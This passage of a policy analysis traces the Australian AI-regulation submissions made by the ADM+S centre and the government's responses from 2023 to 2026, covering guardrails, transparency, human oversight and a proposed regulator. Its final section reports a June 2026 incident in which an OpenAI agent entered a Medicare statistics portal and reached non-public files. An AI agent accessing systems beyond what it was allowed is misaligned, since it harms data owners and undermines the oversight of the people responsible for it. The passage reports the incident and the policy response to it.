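An assessment can also go wrong if it assumes a typical user. Weatherall and colleagues cited the 2023 Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which researchers from the centre produced with the telecommunications company Telstra. It scores people from 0 to 100 on how well they can access, afford and use digital technology. By this measure, 23.6 per cent of Australians were "excluded" or "highly excluded", meaning they scored below 61.

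First Nations people scored 7.5 points lower than other Australians. The gap was 21.6 points in remote areas and 23.5 in very remote ones.

These figures measure access, not harm from AI, and the percentage depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They still matter for the benefit program because, if the agency sends its warning through an online account, the people least likely to see it are often those who most need the payment. The centre added that excluded people are under-represented in training data and have little chance to influence how others design and govern AI.

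### Supply chains and certifiers

The agency may also know little about what it has bought. Its program may depend on a cloud provider, a model developer, companies that collect and sell data, and workers who label it. The centre argued that responsibility can't rest only with the last organisation in the chain, especially if another is better placed to fix the fault. It noted that the European draft gave developers and deployers different duties.

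Europe also checks products before sale through a process called conformity assessment. Standards bodies turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and a product that meets those specifications is presumed to comply with the law. For some products, private certifiers known as notified bodies do the checking. Weatherall and colleagues warned that Australia has no comparable network, and that its product safety law isn't designed to harmonise a market of many countries. They also doubted that certifiers could test for effects on human rights, and noted that most software has no established history of safety testing.

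Their doubts have held up so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The European Union said compliance had proved harder than expected partly because standards and assessment arrangements were late. A country without Europe's institutions could hardly expect to set up certification faster, though the delays don't prove that certification can't work for AI.

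### What transparency should mean

The centre thought that a duty to be "transparent", if left undefined, would let each firm choose the meaning that suited it, so it broke the duty into four questions.

- For what purpose? Investigators of a serious crash need far more about a driverless car than a shopper needs about a robot vacuum cleaner.
- For whom? The audience may be the public, the person affected, a court, a regulator, an auditor or an independent researcher.
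- Of what? This could be the system's limits, its training data, its place in a larger decision process, or the reasons for one result.
- How? A firm can publish information, release it on request, or simply not obstruct outsiders who test the system.

The duties would increase with the risk. Governments would usually have to disclose more than businesses, and trade-secret claims like the one in *O'Brien* would be limited.

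The submission also distinguishes three levels of technical access. With descriptive access, an outsider can read the documentation and logs. With query access, they can choose inputs and see the outputs. With debugging access, they can examine the system as its developer would.

In the tenant's case, documents might show that the program treats a shared address as evidence of a relationship. Queries would let her advocate enter two flatmates' details and see whether the program stops their payments. Debugging access might show which data caused the error. A regulator could reasonably demand all three, while the tenant mostly needs a plain explanation and a way to correct the record. The centre stressed the need for a way to correct the record, because information that people can't act on is unlikely to earn their trust. It also cited research suggesting that explanations can make people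 too confident in a system.

The department's proposals fell short of this standard. The "notice" it proposed would disclose only that AI was involved, and low-risk systems would not require any notice.

### Data quality and human oversight

The department had left out data quality, which was a baseline duty in the European draft, from its requirements for medium- and high-risk systems. The Privacy Act has some rules on data quality, but only for personal information. The centre wanted assurance that data were relevant and good enough for the purpose.

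Weatherall and colleagues thought the department was too optimistic about human oversight. One of the department's main safeguards for higher-risk systems was a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system or approves its results. Weatherall and colleagues wrote that this person is often "more a symbol of good governance" than a proven protection. They cited research going back to 1983 which found that monitoring gets harder as the automated task gets more complex.

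The submission described three ways in which human oversight can backfire. Oversight can cause delay, as when a satellite must avoid debris and can't wait for a signal from Earth. It can have odd legal effects, as in *Pintarich*, where the court's insistence on a human mental process let the tax office disown its letter. It can also hide faults, because reviewers examine the official's final decision and overlook the score that shaped it.

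The last problem is the most relevant to government. An officer with two minutes for each file will probably approve whatever the program recommends, and the agency can then say that a person decided. The satellite example is a poor guide to benefit decisions, because an agency nearly always has time to check before it stops a payment. In aged care, assessors who could see that a result was wrong had no power to override it. Officers need the time, information and authority to disagree, and a rule that only requires a human to be involved provides none of these.

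The centre applied the same caution to Robodebt. It argued that blaming the scheme on the lack of human involvement let politicians present a policy failure as a technical one. The policy was to make people disprove their debts so that the government could pursue far more debts.

### Foundation models

Risk management depends on someone being able to foresee the risks, which Weatherall and colleagues doubted was possible for the largest models. They argued that even experts could not predict everything these models could do, that the training data were too vast to check properly, and that many risks became apparent only in a particular use. A modest improvement in the model could also turn a low-risk use into a high-risk one.

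No one in the supply chain knows enough to manage all the risks. The developer doesn't see every use, and the firm that builds an app on a model doesn't know how the developer trained it. The centre therefore wanted a mechanism to collect model users' reports of harm and pass them to whoever could act, but it didn't say who would run it.

On very large models, the submission referred the department to Gradient Institute's *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023). The institute, an Australian research organisation, said that the department had failed to acknowledge new risks to public safety from highly capable models. It also thought the proposed levels would misdirect controls because they did not target the risks of each particular application.

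In 2023 European legislators were still arguing about the same problem. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to leave general-purpose models for a later law, while the Parliament wanted them in the AI Act. The Parliament largely prevailed, and the final Act has a separate chapter on these models, in force since August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the chapter regulates the models by their capabilities, whereas the rules for AI systems are based on risk.

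The centre also worried about who controls knowledge. Few companies can afford to build the leading models, and those that start early gain from their users' data. If people come to rely on a few models for information, the models' owners gain influence over what the public believes. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that Australia might need to guarantee its researchers and teachers access to the models, since developers could otherwise favour researchers in their own countries.

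## The 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails and what the government did

The government published its interim response to the 2023 consultation on 17 January 2024. Drawing on more than 500 submissions, it concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It also wrote that low public trust in AI "acts as a handbrake on business adoption" (quoted in Campbell 2024, *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response*). The government promised to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings and to appoint experts to advise on them.

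Campbell, writing for the centre's website, identified two places where the response used the centre's work. The response included a diagram of the harms that can occur at each stage of an AI system's life, which drew on the 2023 submission, and it cited a report on generative AI that two of the centre's professors had co-led. Neither shows that the centre changed a policy. The centre had argued for acting before harm occurs, but so had the department in its own discussion paper.

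The centre was more directly involved in the next stage. Three of its professors, Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, sat on the AI Expert Group with Bill Simpson-Young of Gradient Institute, which collaborates with the centre. The group led the development of the government's proposals, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). While the group was working, the centre also made a submission to a Senate inquiry into AI. That submission (ADM+S, 2024) drew on the one from 2023.

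Weatherall therefore helped to prepare the government's proposals and then helped to write the centre's response to them. Her expertise was a good reason to appoint her, but her two roles mean the centre was not an outsider when it supported the proposals. We can't tell from the group's membership who contributed which idea.

### The proposals paper

The department released its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* on 5 September 2024 and gave the public until 4 October to respond. By 17 October it had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

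The department proposed principles for deciding whether a use of AI was high-risk, rather than a list of high-risk uses like Europe's. An organisation would consider possible harm to people's human rights, health and safety, and legal position; to groups and their collective cultural rights; and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be.

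The department treated general-purpose AI (GPAI), which includes foundation models, separately. It proposed applying the guardrails to all GPAI models because a developer can't assess every use of such a model in advance.

There were ten guardrails, which the department would divide between developers and deployers as appropriate:

1. Set up and publish a process that makes someone accountable for compliance.
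2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the model or system, and monitor it once it is in use.
5. Make sure that people can control the system or intervene.
6. Tell users about decisions, interactions and content that involve AI.
7. Give the people affected a way to challenge the use of AI or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain.
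9. Keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment to certify compliance.

The third and seventh guardrails filled some of the gaps that the centre had complained about in 2023. The department's earlier paper had included no duty on data quality and had offered many people little more than a notice that AI was involved. The tenth guardrail was less promising because Australia still lacked the network of certifiers that Europe was struggling to build.

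The proposed mandatory guardrails also did not require organisations to consult the people their systems affect, although a voluntary safety standard that the government released with them asked for this. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) pointed out the gap in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into government use of AI. They thought the department might have been unsure how to make consultation a legal duty, and referred the committee to a model statute by the American law professor Michele Gilman. The statute would specify the stages at which an organisation must consult, fund the participants and provide for enforcement. Without enforcement, an agency could hold one meeting, ignore what it heard and record that it had consulted.

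### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legal options. Parliament could add the guardrails to existing laws where needed, pass a framework law that adapted existing laws across the economy, or pass a new AI Act.

The options differ in how they would regulate, for example, a company that ranks job applicants with AI and a lender that uses it to score borrowers. Under the first option, parliament might add testing duties to employment law first and to credit law three years later, or never. Under the second, it would define the guardrails once and leave existing regulators to apply them. This would be quicker, but a use that no regulator oversees could still escape them. Under an AI Act, both companies would have the same duties from the start, but the lender might have to answer to an AI regulator as well as a financial one.

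The government meant the guardrails to complement separate reforms of privacy, copyright, digital platforms and automated decision-making, as the University of Technology Sydney noted in its summary (UTS, 2024).

### What the centre asked for

The catalogue entry for the centre's response, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, lists 13 authors (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024). But the centre's own citation, in its submission to the parliamentary inquiry, credits Weatherall, Henry Fraser and Aaron Snoswell, and gives the date as 4 October 2024.

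The centre agreed with the government that Australian law was not fit for AI, because few laws explicitly require an organisation to reduce harm in advance. Angus and colleagues called the guardrails an incomplete answer but "an important step, and one that can be taken now".

The 2024 submission favoured the third option, an AI Act that covers both business and government. The Act could exempt some heavily regulated industries, as in Europe, and impose stricter duties on the public sector. Government agencies would have to comply immediately, even if businesses got time to prepare.

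The case for starting with government was stronger than in 2023 because there were now federal rules to examine. Weatherall and colleagues told the parliamentary inquiry that the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy was weaker than the voluntary standard for business. The policy only advised agencies to consider finding out where they used AI, and it required accountable officials to report new high-risk uses but not existing ones. The United States, by comparison, had a compulsory public inventory with 710 entries. The Digital Transformation Agency has since tightened its policy, and a version in force since December 2025 requires internal registers and impact assessments for some uses.

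The centre also wanted the government to be able to update every part of the scheme without passing a new Act. This included the definition of high risk, the content of the guardrails and the test for which GPAI systems are high-risk. The centre suggested using disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that a minister or agency makes under an Act. The rule-maker must put them before parliament, and members of either house then have 15 sitting days to move to disallow them.

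Suppose companies start using AI agents to negotiate rents, and tenants complain that the agents mislead them. If the detail were in an Act, the government would have to get a bill through both houses before it could classify this use as high-risk. A disallowable instrument would let the government make the change within weeks, and parliament could still reject it.

But the same power would let a minister remove a use from the high-risk category after lobbying by landlords, and the change would stand unless a house of Parliament voted against it. Businesses might also hesitate to invest in compliance if the duties could change every few months. An Act could limit both problems by setting minimum duties and requiring consultation and published reasons before any change. The published summary of the submission doesn't discuss these safeguards.

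### A body with the final word

The last major request was for a central AI body, either a regulator or a commission. Angus and colleagues wanted it to have its own expertise, impose the guardrails across government and keep the rules up to date.

In 2023 the centre had asked for a "central function" attached to a powerful ministry, but its 2024 proposal relied more on legal authority. In a passage that Weatherall and colleagues reproduced for the parliamentary inquiry, the centre argued that the body should work with existing regulators but be the "final word" on safe and responsible AI, with authority over government uses. No federal entity seemed to combine the necessary expertise, legal power and willingness to act. The Digital Transformation Agency could only advise, and the Ombudsman could investigate but not tell agencies how to use AI. Canada's directive, by contrast, was backed by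 the powers of its Treasury.

This was an improvement on the 2023 proposal, because an agency can ignore a well-connected adviser more easily than a binding order, but it didn't settle how independent the body would be. In February 2025 the centre's *Submission to AG Department on ADM Reform*, by Bello y Villarino, Carney and colleagues, called for an independent body to monitor and enforce standards for automated government decisions.

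The centre said the central AI body might not be permanent, which makes sense if other regulators eventually learn enough to take over. But the body's chief job was to keep the rules up to date, and AI is unlikely to stop changing. If the body closed, someone else would need its expertise and its power over agencies, both of which the centre said government lacked.

### An AI Act and the objection from 2023

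In 2023 the centre argued against rules that apply only to AI, with Robodebt as its main example. A year later it supported an AI Act, but it still held its earlier view. Three weeks after the guardrails submission, it told the parliamentary inquiry that the line between AI and other automation in government was neither clear nor important.

The centre gave the inquiry the example of jobseeker profiling. Australia has long used software to estimate a person's risk of long-term unemployment, which affects how much funding an employment service gets for helping them. The original tool used multiple regression, a standard statistical method. The centre understood that the replacement uses machine learning. An AI Act might cover only the replacement, even though both tools produce the same kind of score and jobseekers can't see how either one works.

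By this time the centre also had better evidence from its researchers' mapping of automated systems across the New South Wales public sector. The state's Ombudsman observed that many of these systems would not be covered by any specific regulation, because they fell outside the definitions and criteria of the state's AI framework.

The two positions are compatible if parliament passes two laws, one on AI across the economy and one on automated decisions in government. The government was already consulting on the second law, and the centre asked in *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* for it to cover more than AI. A law with that scope would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

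Neither the AI Act nor the law for government agencies would cover private companies that use simple software. A lender that rejects people with an old points table, for example, would escape the AI Act because the table isn't AI, and the other law because the lender isn't a government agency. The centre had objected to this kind of unequal treatment in 2023. Supporting the AI Act was still reasonable, since the department had offered guardrails only for AI, but the centre accepted a narrower scope than it had first wanted in return for a law that seemed achievable.

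### What others told the department

Organisations outside the centre also supported stronger rules. The Australian Academy of Science also chose the AI Act in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024). The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, called the proposals paper "thoughtfully prepared" in its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) and accepted that existing law might not provide adequate remedies for some of the risks.

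The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA 2024), a technology industry group, was more worried that heavy rules for GPAI could stifle innovation at an early stage and might not match the risks of particular uses. It proposed a whitelist of beneficial uses and wanted the department to keep AI for cybersecurity out of the high-risk category.

The association was partly right about GPAI. The same model can summarise minutes or help decide who gets a loan, and it would be wasteful to impose every duty on its developer because of the second use. But some risks come from what a model can do, whatever its customers want it for. The whitelist has a similar problem, because a security tool with a good purpose can still cause serious harm if it wrongly locks a hospital's staff out of their records. It would be better to assess such tools quickly than to exempt them.

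### From guardrails to a national plan

The proposal lost momentum in 2025. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had made its own submission, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings*, in October 2024. In an interim report in August 2025, it recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished checking existing laws for gaps. The Commission regarded AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

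The centre and the commission disagreed mainly about what the government should do first. The commission wanted to start by finding the gaps, so that businesses wouldn't have to follow two sets of rules for the same risk. The centre thought duties such as testing and record-keeping were useful in any field, so the government could impose them while it worked on the rest. The commission's approach avoids unnecessary rules, but reviewing every relevant law can take years, and people bear the risk in the meantime.

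The government sided with the commission on this point. It published its National AI Plan in December 2025 without adopting the mandatory guardrails or an AI Act. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes each organisation responsible for identifying and responding to harms from its AI, while the government updates existing laws and introduces "targeted laws where needed". The plan met none of the centre's main requests and left the enforcement problem from 2023 unsolved.

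The government also dropped a plan for a permanent advisory body of AI experts. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) complained in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the plan for safety wasn't "much more than a single dot point". Both had worked on the centre's 2024 submission.

The government instead created an AI Safety Institute, which it announced in November 2025. Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The institute had some of the expertise that the centre wanted in a central body, but not the power to impose rules.

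### The Office of AI

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI within his department. The office would coordinate the design of new national AI standards and bring together the government's work on AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The governing Australian Labor Party said in *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) that the standards would speed up approvals and make it easier to verify compliance with requirements on energy, water and safety.

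The office looks more like the central function proposed in the 2023 submission than the regulator proposed in the 2024 one. It has the backing of a powerful ministry, as the centre had wanted, but its announced role is to coordinate. It would not be able to overrule an agency that chose to run a faulty system.

A week later, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities, which included a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work, protection against pricing based on surveillance of customers, and the framework for automated government decisions. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Fraser (2026) welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent.

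The list was closer to the centre's 2023 position than to its 2024 one. It covered activities, such as setting prices or deciding benefits, and several of its measures could apply to simple software as well as AI. But a company whose activity wasn't on the list would have no new duty to test its system, and an AI Act would have filled that gap.

### The Medicare incident and the proposed regulator

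The government moved towards binding rules for AI developers after a security incident. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with data on Australia's public health insurance. The portal is run by Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt.

The agent reached public and non-public files. Albanese said it did not obtain personal details, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the data were aggregated and later became public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). OpenAI called the incident unintentional. The company took months to disclose it, which Albanese considered "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes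 emails and text messages that revealed delays in Canberra as well.

In September the government ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intended. The government was also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harmful AI behaviour.

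On the same day, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most advanced models. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the duties include security controls during development and deployment, risk assessments, third-party evaluations, disclosure of a safety framework, and incident reports. The regulator could impose significant penalties.

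This would meet part of what the centre had asked for. Companies would have binding duties before harm occurs, and a regulator could punish them for failing to act. The centre had found this penalty, the "or what", missing in 2023. Incident reports would also give the government some of the information about faulty models that the centre had wanted collected.

The November duties, however, are much narrower than the 2024 proposals and apply only to the companies that build the most advanced models. They would not cover an employer that buys a biased recruitment tool or a bank that scores borrowers with its own small model. In 2024 the department had proposed guardrails for every general-purpose AI model and for high-risk uses of other AI, with duties for deployers as well as developers.

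The regulator would also lack the authority over government that the centre considered essential. The announcement includes no power to stop Services Australia from using a faulty program to cut benefits, although the regulator could penalise OpenAI if another agent entered the agency's portal. Preventing faulty benefit cuts still depends on the Attorney-General's framework.

There is no evidence that the centre's submissions led to the November announcement. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) and White present it as a response to the Medicare incident. The duties also focus on security and model behaviour, while the centre's main examples were unfair decisions about benefits, housing, credit and work.

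The duties are not yet law. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027, but EconoTimes reported on 20 November that the government had not set a timetable or decided the size of the penalties. The government planned more consultation before drafting a bill.
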